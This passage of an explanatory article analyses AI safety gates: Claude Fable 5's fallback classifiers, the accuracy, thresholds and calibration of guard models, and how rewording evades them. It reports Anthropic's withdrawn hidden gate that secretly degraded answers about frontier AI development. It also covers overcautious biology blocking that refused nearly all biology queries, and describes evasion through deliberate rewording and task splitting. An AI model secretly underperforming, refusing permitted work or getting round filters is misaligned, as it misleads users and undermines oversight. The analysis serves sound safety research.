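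Fallback has smaller drawbacks that the launch post doesn't mention. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1, describes the later rules. After a flag, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back, so one false alarm can weaken many answers. Switching back may not help, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also read files, search results and other material that the user did not write.

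Some false alarms cost users money. Anthropic charges for certain requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including those the biology classifier stops, and charges separately for the Opus reply. The company's reason is that free refusals would make coordinated attacks on the classifiers cheaper. It charges only in the categories where it had measured the fewest false alarms as of September 2026. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flag then pauses the conversation and lets them edit the message.

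By then the fallback model depended on the subject of the request. Opus 5, a newer model, answered flagged biology and chemistry requests, while Opus 4.8 still handled those about offensive cybersecurity. Opus 5 has its own gate, and according to the deeplearning.ai newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, that gate also sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

The help page covers only Fable 5 and 5.1, so later versions may have different fallback models and charges.

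### The dispute over hidden safeguards

At its launch, Fable 5 had a further gate for requests to help develop frontier language models, for example by building the systems that train them. Instead of falling back to Opus 4.8, the software let Fable 5 answer these requests but made its answers less useful, and it did not tell the user. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

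Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card on how this worked. The methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal calculations with steering vectors, and fine-tuning a small number of its parameters. Changing the prompt works the same way as a soft gate, but the aim is to make the answer worse instead of better.

Anthropic gave separate reasons for having the gate and for hiding it. The company feared that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop the people most willing to break them. Anthropic hid the gate because users can probe a visible safeguard, according to a company statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’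 AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). A visible gate must therefore withstand repeated attempts to get around it, and building one takes time. A hidden gate could be narrower, so Anthropic could release it quickly and with very few false alarms.

Critics objected to how false alarms would affect users. Ready (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, wrote as the developer of a small travel app with custom-trained search models. If Claude gave bad advice on such a model, Ready could not tell whether Claude was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. The 0.03% estimate did little to reassure Ready, because ordinary companies increasingly do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago, and Anthropic had drawn no clear line between the two.

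The Interconnects article accepted the visible gates for cybersecurity and biology as frustrating but consistent. It called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned", and it argued that the unannounced gate for AI research seemed designed to protect Anthropic's competitive position. It also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a downgrade there, as it had for other subjects.

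Anthropic adopted that design within days. The company apologised and told reporters, "We made the wrong tradeoff." By 11 June it had revised the system card, and flagged requests about frontier model development now go to an Opus model with a notice. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category. The Interconnects author said the quick correction did not fully restore trust.

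Anthropic is right that notices help attackers probe the gate, since each one shows which wording failed. But secrecy also hides false alarms from users, who are best placed to report them. On its help page, the company asks for feedback when a classifier blocks legitimate work, so that it can narrow the classifier. Users who don't know about a false alarm may also act on the weakened answer, when a notice would have let them rephrase the request, use another tool or at least treat the reply with more care.

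### Soft gates

A soft gate tries to avoid both refusals and downgrades. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, the source of the formula for hard gates, Huang and colleagues propose a guard model that returns a label c and a short written explanation e. The software adds both to the user's message x, and the main model f answers the combined text:

x̃ = [Risk = c; Explanation = e] ‖ x

y = f(x̃)

The symbol ‖ means the software joins the texts end to end. For a harmless message with no complications, the software passes x on unchanged.

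The guard model, GuardAdvisor, also generates advice for two kinds of harmless message. One is noisy text, such as a question full of typing errors, where the advice is meant to stop the main model from misreading it. The other is a request that the main model cannot honestly fulfil. For example, if a user asks for the live Paris forecast from the Weather Channel, the advice is that the main model has no access to live data and should not present old information as current.

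To train GuardAdvisor, the researchers collected more than 200,000 labelled queries and had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, write the explanations. Training on these examples alone made GuardAdvisor overcautious, and it handled only 69% of harmless test queries correctly. Further training with rewards for correct labels and consistent explanations raised this to 95%, but the share of harmful queries it handled correctly fell from 98% to 86%. A false alarm does less harm with a soft gate than with a hard one, so accepting more misses to avoid false alarms is questionable here.

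The main experiment compared answers that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, gave with and without advice. A language model chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers repeated the test with advice from two general models instead of GuardAdvisor. The table shows how often each version won, and the rest were ties.

| Source of advice | Noisy text: advised answer won | Noisy text: original won | Honesty: advised answer won | Honesty: original won |
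|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63.1% | 34.3% | 68.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 39.5% | 59.1% | 54.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.1% | 52.2% | 64.0% | 33.6% |

GuardAdvisor's advice helped about twice as often as it hurt. On noisy text, advice from the general models did more harm than good, even though one of them, GPT-4o, is much stronger than the model it advised. The honesty results probably overstate how well the method works, because the judge's instructions ranked an open admission of limits above a correct solution, and the advice encourages such admissions.

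Both tests used harmless messages, so neither measured how the main model treats advice about a harmful one. Huang and colleagues also report that their method reduces unnecessary refusals, but they support this with only two worked examples. In one, the advice steers the model towards romantic, non-explicit writing in response to a creative request that a hard gate would have refused. In the other, the model answers a factual question about reproductive health.

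The method costs little time on average. The researchers measured the delay with two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, while they varied the share r of harmful messages. Their setup assumed that the main model starts over after a flag. For the Llama model, the published averages fit a simple formula:

extra time per message ≈ 22 ms + r × 443 ms

GuardAdvisor takes about 22 milliseconds for every message, and a second run of the main model adds about 443 milliseconds for each harmful one. If 5% of messages are harmful, as in the charity's invented example, the average delay is 44 milliseconds, or 5.4%. Across both models and all the shares tested, from 0.1% to 10%, the increase ranged from 2.3% to 10.1%. The calculation counts a second run only for harmful messages, although the method also adds advice to noisy and unanswerable ones. A service whose users make many typing errors would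 see longer delays than these figures.

Operators with enough memory can avoid most of this delay by starting both models at the same time and interrupting the main one if GuardAdvisor flags the message. A flagged message then takes only about 22 milliseconds longer than usual, and a harmless one has no added delay.

### Whether the model follows the advice

With a soft gate, a flagged query still reaches the main model, which may answer it despite the warning. If a user of the charity's chatbot asks for a starvation diet, GuardAdvisor can label the request correctly and explain the danger, but the main model can still write the diet. The request may also include instructions to disregard any safety advice.

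Huang and colleagues address this objection with a mathematical argument. They define β(e) as an upper limit on the probability that the main model gives an unsafe answer despite explanation e. If R is the expected harm of a reply on a scale from 0 to 1, then

R(soft gate) ≤ R(hard gate) + β(e) × P(flag)

where P(flag) is the probability that the guard model flags the message. A soft gate is thus almost as safe as a hard one if β(e) is close to zero. The researchers expect it to be very small, because a specific explanation should make the main model more likely to begin its reply with a refusal. But they never measure it. The central safety claim for the soft gate therefore rests on an untested assumption about the main model.

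Part of the argument is that more informative advice cannot increase the lowest achievable rate of unsafe answers. This is true for a model that makes the best possible use of what it reads, but real models don't always do so, as GPT-4o's unhelpful advice on noisy text suggests.

The paper gives a formula for using a test to set an upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers. A tester would collect N harmful messages that the guard model has flagged, let the main model answer them with the advice, and count the unsafe answers. With 95% confidence, the true rate is at most the observed rate plus √(ln 40 / 2N). If 1,000 such messages produced no unsafe answers, the true rate could still be as high as 4.3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take more than 18,000 messages, again with no unsafe answers. The result would apply only to messages like those in the test, and a new main model would need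 a new test.

Huang and colleagues also offer a way to make β(e) exactly zero by forcing the main model to produce the refusal whenever the guard model labels a message harmful. Their proof shows that the system then behaves exactly like a hard gate. The creative request and the health question would get refusals again if the guard model labelled them harmful.

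## How accurate gates are and where to set the threshold

The best threshold for a gate depends on what each kind of mistake costs.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a gate estimates that a message is risky with probability p. Flagging the message is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of flagging is (1 − p) × C_fa, where C_fa is the cost of a false alarm. Passing it is a mistake with probability p, so the expected cost of passing is p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

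(1 − p) × C_fa < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. The gate will then flag many messages that are almost certainly harmless. But if 100 messages each carry a 2% risk, flagging them all causes about 98 false alarms, while passing them all causes about two misses, which are as bad as 198 false alarms.

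Where flagged messages go affects the threshold by changing C_fa. Suppose the 99-to-1 ratio applies to a gate that refuses flagged messages, and the operator starts sending them to a fallback model instead, which makes each false alarm one-fifth as harmful. A miss is now 495 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the threshold falls to 0.2%. C_miss should include only the harm that a flag would have prevented. If the language model safely declines nine out of ten risky messages that reach it, the average miss does a tenth as much harm, and the original threshold of 1% rises to about 9%.

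The rule assumes that the operator knows how harmful each kind of error is, but the harm of missing a suicidal message has to be estimated. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to do this. The team's software read patients' messages to Cerebral, an American telehealth company, and passed possible crises to specialists. A false alarm therefore took some of a specialist's time but did not deprive the patient of an answer. The team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid one missed crisis. After discussing the replies, the group settled on 20.

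The formula turns this ratio into a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%. But the deployed system used 1%, which would imply a ratio of 99 to 1 if its scores were true probabilities, and they probably were not. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the lowest total cost on labelled data, and this method can compensate for scores that are systematically too high or too low.

### Whether the scores are probabilities

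A gate's scores are calibrated if they match how often messages turn out to be risky. For example, one in twenty of the messages that score 5% should be risky. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured calibration for six general language models on about 1,400 items from seven public test sets. All six were overconfident, meaning their scores were too close to 0 or 1.

Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts each score p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and divides the result by a constant T. The best T ranged from 2.7 for the least overconfident model to 9.0 for the most. A raw score of 1% has log-odds of −4.6. Dividing by 2.7 gives −1.7 (a probability of 15%), and dividing by 9.0 gives −0.51 (37%). A 1% threshold on the most overconfident model's raw scores could therefore pass messages with more than a one-in-three chance of being harmful.

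The correction reduced the average calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It cannot make a gate better at separating risky messages from harmless ones, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. It also changes which raw score corresponds to a 1% risk.

Even the corrected scores would be wrong for most chatbots, because about half of Hu's test items were harmful. If only 1% of a chatbot's real messages are risky, the operator has to divide the odds implied by each score by 99, so a score of 50% means a risk of 1%. This adjustment assumes that risky and harmless messages each resemble those in the test set, and it requires the operator to know how common risky messages are. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tests guard models at the default threshold of 0.5 and gives a common excuse for it, which is that developers often don't know the real proportion.

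An operator who changes the gate's model also has to reset the threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six candidate models for a gate that decides when software should offer its user a hint. The threshold that produced a 2% false-alarm rate varied more than threefold across the models, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when it ran at another's threshold. The model that ranked cases best was also the worst calibrated, so a developer who picks a gate by its ranking score alone may get unreliable probabilities. Thresholds can also fail when the messages change. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) found that thresholds set on curated harmless prompts often caused more false alarms than intended on real users' messages.

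Some guard models give scores so extreme that adjusting the threshold has almost no effect. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, tested a guard that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict on text or images, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When Na required a false-alarm rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard skips the reasoning and produces smoother scores, with an average calibration error of 4.3%, but it still needs a carefully chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless replies when it checked them sentence by sentence.

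An operator with enough staff can use two thresholds and send the uncertain messages between them to a person. In Hu's tests, the error rate of Google's Gemma 2 9B fell from 17.3% to 8.4% when the half of the items it was least confident about were removed. Doing the same for OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, helped much less because the model was often wrong with high confidence, and its error rate on the remaining half was still 24.7%. The operator of a busy chatbot could not have people read half its messages, so the two thresholds would have to be much closer together.

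### What rarity does to precision

A good result on a test set may not show how many false alarms a gate will raise in use. In *Training an AI Chatbot to Manage Health in Underserved Populations*, Ihle, Wicks and colleagues (2026) developed JUN, a health chatbot for women of childbearing age on probation or under similar supervision. Its crisis detector gives GPT-4o mini examples similar to the user's message and uses it to classify whether the message describes a crisis.

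The researchers tested the detector on 178 messages, of which 104 were crises and 74 were not. Its recall was 0.83 and its precision 0.98, which correspond to 86 crises flagged, 18 missed and two false alarms. The false-alarm rate was therefore 2 out of 74, or 2.7%.

Crises made up 58% of the test set, a far larger share than a health chatbot is likely to see. Suppose instead that 1% of 10,000 real messages were crises and that the detector made errors at the same rates:

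| | Test set | 10,000 messages, 1% crises |
|---|---|---|
| Crises | 104 | 100 |
| Crises flagged | 86 | 83 |
| Harmless messages | 74 | 9,900 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 2 | 268 |
| All messages flagged | 88 | 351 |
| Precision | 98% | 24% |

The detector itself is unchanged, but more than three-quarters of its flags are now false alarms. If π is the share of messages that are risky, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

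precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If one message in a hundred is a crisis, the detector's precision is (0.01 × 0.83) / (0.01 × 0.83 + 0.99 × 0.027) = 0.0083 / 0.0350, or about 24%. If one message in a thousand is a crisis, precision falls to 3%.

These estimates are rough because they depend on two false alarms. With 74 harmless test messages, a 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.3% to 9.4%, so if 1% of messages are crises, precision could be anywhere from 8% to 72%. The harmless messages also included artificial ones, which may have been easier or harder to classify than what users type. Measuring a low false-alarm rate well requires thousands of harmless messages, which are the easiest kind to collect.

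A well-chosen threshold can still give low precision. If a missed crisis is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the 17 misses and 268 false alarms in the example are together as bad as 1,951 false alarms. Never flagging anything would be as bad as 9,900. The misses account for 86% of the harm from the detector's errors, so under these assumptions the operator should probably lower the threshold and accept even lower precision.

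Precision can also be higher on real messages than on a test set. On a test set in which about a third of the messages were crises, Swaminathan and colleagues' system flagged 88% of the harmless messages, and its precision was 35%. Its precision rose to 66% on the 102,471 messages that patients sent in October 2022, although only 0.55% of them were crises. The harmless test messages were unusually hard to classify because many came from patients in the week before a crisis. Ordinary messages, such as those about rescheduling an appointment, are much easier.

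The system also had a keyword filter, which removed about 90% of live messages before the statistical model scored the rest. This raised the share of crises among the messages to be scored from about 0.5% to 5.4%. The model flagged 3% of the remaining harmless messages, a rate that would have made its precision very low if it had scored every message. The reported recall of 97.5% is less certain because specialists learned of missed crises only when other staff reported them, and the researchers counted every other unflagged message as harmless.

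### How accurate guard models are

Huang and colleagues compared several guard models on 3,063 harmful and 5,711 harmless prompts. The last two columns of the table apply their results to the eating disorders charity's 1,000 messages, 50 of which are risky.

| Model | Harmful prompts correct | Harmless prompts correct | Risky messages flagged (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
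| Llama Guard 3 | 96.1% | 57.1% | 48 | 408 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.2% | 64.4% | 47 | 339 |
| WildGuard | 89.1% | 91.7% | 45 | 79 |
| Granite Guardian | 89.1% | 92.1% | 45 | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 95.4% | 44 | 44 |
| GuardAdvisor | 86.0% | 95.1% | 43 | 47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.1% | 96.3% | 40 | 36 |

Meta's Llama Guard 3 would catch three more risky messages than the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, but would also raise 329 more false alarms. It would be the better choice only if a miss did roughly 100 times as much harm as a false alarm.

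The comparison is not quite even. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GuardAdvisor had to give both a label and an explanation that fitted it, while the other models only had to give a label. Also, 1,725 of the harmless prompts came from the WildGuard developers' test set, which may have helped WildGuard.

Differences between models can reflect caution, skill or both. Further training made GuardAdvisor less cautious and more skilled. Its accuracy rose from 69% to 95% on harmless prompts and fell from 98% to 86% on harmful ones. Most of the loss on harmful prompts came when the researchers added harmless material from datasets that the model had not seen in its initial training. With seven such datasets, accuracy rose to 87.5% on harmless prompts and fell to 84.3% on harmful ones. This was mainly a shift towards leniency, much like raising the threshold. The researchers then balanced the categories in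 the training data, which made the model better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart and raised the figures to 95.1% and 86.0%.

The best version depends on the operator. At the charity, the final version would raise about 248 fewer false alarms than the initial version but miss about six more risky messages. The overcautious initial version would be better if a miss were more than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm.

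Later benchmarks found different error rates for the same models. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts. PolyGuard-8B, the best on prompts, missed 9.6% of unsafe ones and flagged 9.1% of safe ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 missed unsafe prompts considerably more often than they flagged safe ones, whereas in Huang and colleagues' test they flagged safe prompts more often than they missed unsafe ones. Hu also found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, compared with 4% in Huang and colleagues' test.

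Google's ShieldGemma shows a similar reversal. It missed 50.2% of Hu's harmful items, but on Wu and colleagues' prompts it mainly raised false alarms. Hu notes that ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it misses most of the harmful material in a test set with broader categories. A guard's accuracy depends heavily on how well its policy matches the test, so operators cannot infer from a published score even whether the guard will be too strict or too lenient for their users.

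Wu and colleagues took their unsafe prompts from a purpose-built test collection and their safe ones from real conversations, so a guard could score well partly by recognising the style of the source. Three language models then labelled the prompts by majority vote, so the scores measure agreement with those models. The test sets of Huang, Wu and Hu all include some disguised requests, and an overall score can hide much worse results on those.

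False alarms remain common in the newest comparison. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a processor chip for language models, also gives results for two guard models by the chip's makers on public benchmarks in six languages. On one measure of false alarms, their larger guard flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. The makers ran this test themselves, but even at their larger guard's rate, the charity would get about 93 false alarms per 1,000 messages.

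To choose between gates, an operator can combine both error rates with the costs. Hu uses the formula

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

where π is the share of harmful messages, FA the false-alarm rate, Miss the miss rate and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. The table below applies the formula to three of the general models that Hu tested and to two trivial policies. It assumes 1,000 messages, of which ten are harmful, and gives costs in units of one false alarm.

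| Gate | FA | Miss | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 20 | Cost if λ = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0% | 100% | 10 | 200 | 990 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 102 | 205 | 633 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% | 59 | 106 | 303 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 185 | 202 | 270 |
| Always flags | 100% | 0% | 990 | 990 | 990 |

Hu recommends OLMo when harmful content is rare, because it raises relatively few false alarms. But if misses are no worse than false alarms, having no gate leads to less total harm from errors than using any of these models. As misses become worse relative to false alarms, Qwen becomes better than no gate before OLMo does. OLMo is therefore never the best of those three choices by this measure, however rare harmful content is. The table's figures hold only if the error rates from Hu's balanced test sets also apply to real messages. The models also used a fixed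 decision rule, and adjusting each one's threshold to the relative harm of misses and false alarms could change the order.

### Fable 5's biology classifier

Anthropic deliberately made the biology gate for Claude Fable 5 overcautious, so at launch it sent almost all biology queries to the fallback model. In a 7 August update, Anthropic explained that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere, for example to develop a biological weapon, and judged that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". In the cost formula, such a large C_miss pushes the threshold close to zero, which is tolerable because the fallback model keeps C_fa low.

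The company describes a safety margin between clearly harmless requests and dual-use requests, which can serve both legitimate research and weapons development. Requests in the margin are very likely harmless, but the classifier blocks them. At launch, the margin was so wide that it affected people trying to understand their symptoms or lab results. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the deeplearning.ai newsletter, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

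To narrow the margin, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in much more detail. After experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, Anthropic produced new training data and retrained the classifier. The retraining cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

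A drop in fallbacks does not by itself show that the classifier improved, since raising the threshold would also have reduced them. Anthropic says the new classifier is better at recognising subtle differences between harmless and dual-use requests. To verify this, outsiders would need the miss rates before and after the update, and Anthropic has published neither. It says only that the classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use content and, on its help page, that the checks are meant to catch "a large fraction" of dual-use biology queries.

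Given the 85% figure, if the new classifier still catches every request it should, those requests can make up at most 15% of the original number of flags, so at least 85% of the flags at launch were false alarms. If the original precision was higher than 15%, the update must have introduced some misses. Both cases are possible, and a company that fears a catastrophe might reasonably accept precision far below 15%.

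### When people disagree about what is risky

A gate's accuracy is measured by comparing its labels with labels that somebody has declared correct, and those depend on the definition used. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. Under a narrow definition, which required a real person to be explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, 1,317 conversations (0.21%) qualified. Under a broad definition, which also included conversations that touched on mental health only in passing, 30,394 (4.90%) qualified, 23 times as many.

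A gate that flags exactly the 30,394 conversations in the broad group is perfect by the broad definition. By the narrow one, its recall is still 100%, assuming that the broad group contains the narrow one, but its precision is only 4.3%. A gate that flags only the 1,317 conversations in the narrow group is perfect by the narrow definition but misses 95.7% of the broad group. An operator who sends people in distress to a helpline might want the narrow definition, while one who wants a clinician to approve every statement about mental health would need the broad one.

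The definition of risk also determines what share of conversations count as risky, which affects the precision of an imperfect gate. With the JUN detector's error rates, precision would be about 6% if 0.21% of conversations were risky and 61% if 4.90% were.

The percentages are uncertain because the classifier makes mistakes. McBain and colleagues checked it on 370 conversations that two people labelled, and it wrongly flagged about 5% of those unrelated to mental health. False alarms at that rate could account for the entire 4.90%. The sample is small and its labels may not match the broad definition exactly, so this does not prove that the true figure is near zero. But the published confidence interval, 4.84% to 4.95%, reflects only sampling error, so it is much too narrow as a range for the true prevalence.

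The two reviewers agreed on 94% of the 370 conversations, but they would have agreed on about 83% by assigning labels at random in the same proportions, because most conversations had nothing to do with mental health. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the reviewers achieved, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Annotators can disagree even when they are given the same written policy. For *CourtGuard* (2026), three people labelled chatbot replies according to one safety policy. They were unanimous on an average of 87.7% of replies, but on only 64% in the test set with the least agreement. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) identifies three causes of disagreement between language models used as annotators. Some misapply the task, for example by judging the user's prompt instead of the reply. Others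 interpret an unclear policy differently, perhaps because it does not cover hypothetical scenarios. Others have different values, for example about how openly a chatbot should discuss sex. Better instructions can reduce the first two kinds of disagreement, but when values differ, the operator has to decide whose judgement counts.

Labelling mistakes distort a gate's measured recall most when risky messages are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are risky, and that reviewers label all of these correctly but mistake 1% of the harmless ones for risky. They label 199 messages as risky, of which 99 are harmless. A perfect gate would flag only the 100 risky messages, so its measured recall would be about 50%. Reviewing every message labelled risky a second time would remove most of these errors with little extra work.

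Qwen3Guard has a separate label, "Controversial", for messages whose safety depends on context or policy. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), counting these messages as unsafe gives a better match with stricter test sets. Operators can decide how to count them to suit their own policy, but having this option can also inflate benchmark scores. In the main accuracy comparison in *Exstill*, each guard's score on a test set is the better of two results, one with controversial messages counted as unsafe and one with them counted as safe. An operator has to choose between the two before any messages arrive, so may get a lower score than the published one.

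## What rewording does to a gate

A gate can give different labels to two texts that mean the same thing. Users can cause this by accident, because they phrase the same question in many ways, or on purpose, by rewording a request until the gate passes it.

### Innocent rewording

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models on paraphrases not written to fool them. The paraphrased texts were chatbot replies, not users' messages, so the results apply most directly to a check on the draft answer. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, replied to prompts from a hate speech research dataset. The same model then rephrased each reply several times and judged whether each new version kept the meaning, and the researchers discarded those that didn't.

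Each guard scored every version for safety from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counted as unsafe. A reply "flipped" if at least one of its paraphrases scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original. The table groups the replies by the guard's score for the original.

| Guard model | Flips, original confidently unsafe (up to 0.25) | Flips, original in between | Flips, original confidently safe (0.75 or more) |
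|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The "unsafe" verdicts look far less stable than the "safe" ones, but the first column probably rests on very few replies. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the group sizes, but 5 flips in 14 replies would produce 35.71%, and 17 in 32 fits 53.12%. With 14 replies, a 95% confidence interval for the 35.71% figure runs from 13% to 65%, so the ranking of the guards in that column means little. The last column must rest on many more replies, since a rate of 0.06% requires at least about 1,500.

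The measure also rises with the number of paraphrases, because a reply counts as flipped if the guard changes its verdict on any one of them. If a guard changed its verdict on 5% of paraphrases at random, about 40% of replies with ten paraphrases each would count as flipped.

Some flips reflect a change of meaning. When the researchers tested their judging model on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 83% but rejected most of the true paraphrases. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. The new sentence lets authorised people in, so a higher score is reasonable. Another reply proposed shutting people with mental disabilities away from society. Its score rose from 0.26 to 0.87 when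 a paraphrase recommended separating them for their own protection. The guard was wrong to score this paraphrase so much higher, because it makes the same proposal in a gentler tone.

Ordinary paraphrase is also a mild test compared with a change of style. Rewriting replies as Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama or pirate talk flipped the verdict on between 6% and 49% of the replies confidently rated safe, depending on the guard.

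### Training for consistent verdicts

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score paraphrases alike, which needs no new human labels. For each set of paraphrases, the software picks a target score, and the training pulls every version's score towards it. With the average as the target, the guards became consistent partly by rating more texts as safe, and their accuracy on a benchmark with human labels fell. The researchers therefore chose a more cautious target:

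- If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is close to the less safe majority.
- If a few score much less safe than the rest, it is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th percentile.

Flips among replies that the guards confidently rated unsafe fell from an average of 52% to 8%, and benchmark accuracy rose for five of the six guards. But the training also moves replies between confidence groups, so the 52% and 8% describe different sets of replies. It is fairer to split the replies only at 0.5, where the guard's verdict changes. With that split, flips among replies rated unsafe fell from an average of 68% to 45%, while flips among replies rated safe rose from 1.6% to 2.6%.

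Suppose a guard rates 50 of 1,000 replies as unsafe. At those average rates, the training would reduce flips among those 50 from 34 to 22 but increase flips among the other 950 from 15 to 25, so the total would only fall from 49 to 47. The training may still be worthwhile, because a flip on a flagged reply means that rewording can get it past the guard, and a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm.

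There is less evidence on how innocent rewording affects input gates. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes a suitable test, but applies it to chat models rather than separate gates. The test uses five paraphrases of each harmless prompt to find cases where the model accepts one wording and refuses another.

GOV.UK Chat had a similar problem with real users. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that some people in its website pilot phrased questions in ways the chatbot could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer at all. The team responded by letting the chatbot ask a clarifying question. It now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. Users have to send one more message when the chatbot asks for clarification, but this is often better than getting an unhelpful template reply.

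### Why deliberate rewording can work

A paraphrase that isn't meant to evade a gate gets past it only by luck, but someone who can see which attempts fail can keep trying. Several features of gates make that person more likely to succeed.

The gate is often much smaller than the model behind it, so the model may understand a request that the gate does not. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove an extreme version of this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. They construct a language model that can solve such a puzzle and act on the message inside. A filter much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle. If the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, the filter cannot even distinguish a prompt that hides a harmful message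 from a harmless prompt.

The theorem rules out a fast input filter that is guaranteed to work for every model. It does not show how often real gates fail, because the model in the proof is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge. A related theorem shows that even an output filter that uses more computation than the model can fail if the harm in an answer is hard to recognise.

A gate may also receive less of the conversation than the model does, which was the problem with the follow-up request for a weekly starvation plan. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a similar problem with whole tasks. If a user splits a harmful task into queries that each look harmless, a detector that checks them one by one lacks the context to recognise that the task is harmful.

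The hardest cases are those where the harm depends on how somebody uses the answer, as when a security engineer and a criminal send identical requests. According to Anthropic, a legitimate security test differs from an attack in who does it and with what authorisation. The text of a request cannot prove either. Anthropic also warns that sophisticated users can make dangerous biology look like ordinary research.

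### How much accuracy falls on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a professional setting. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was 33.8%. A version of Granite Guardian had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

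These figures exaggerate the effect for some guards because the two sets had different mixes. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that passed everything would therefore score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Young's totals allow a fairer comparison, using only the harmful prompts:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
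|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, while Llama Guard's almost disappears. Llama Guard was simply poor at catching harmful prompts in both sets.

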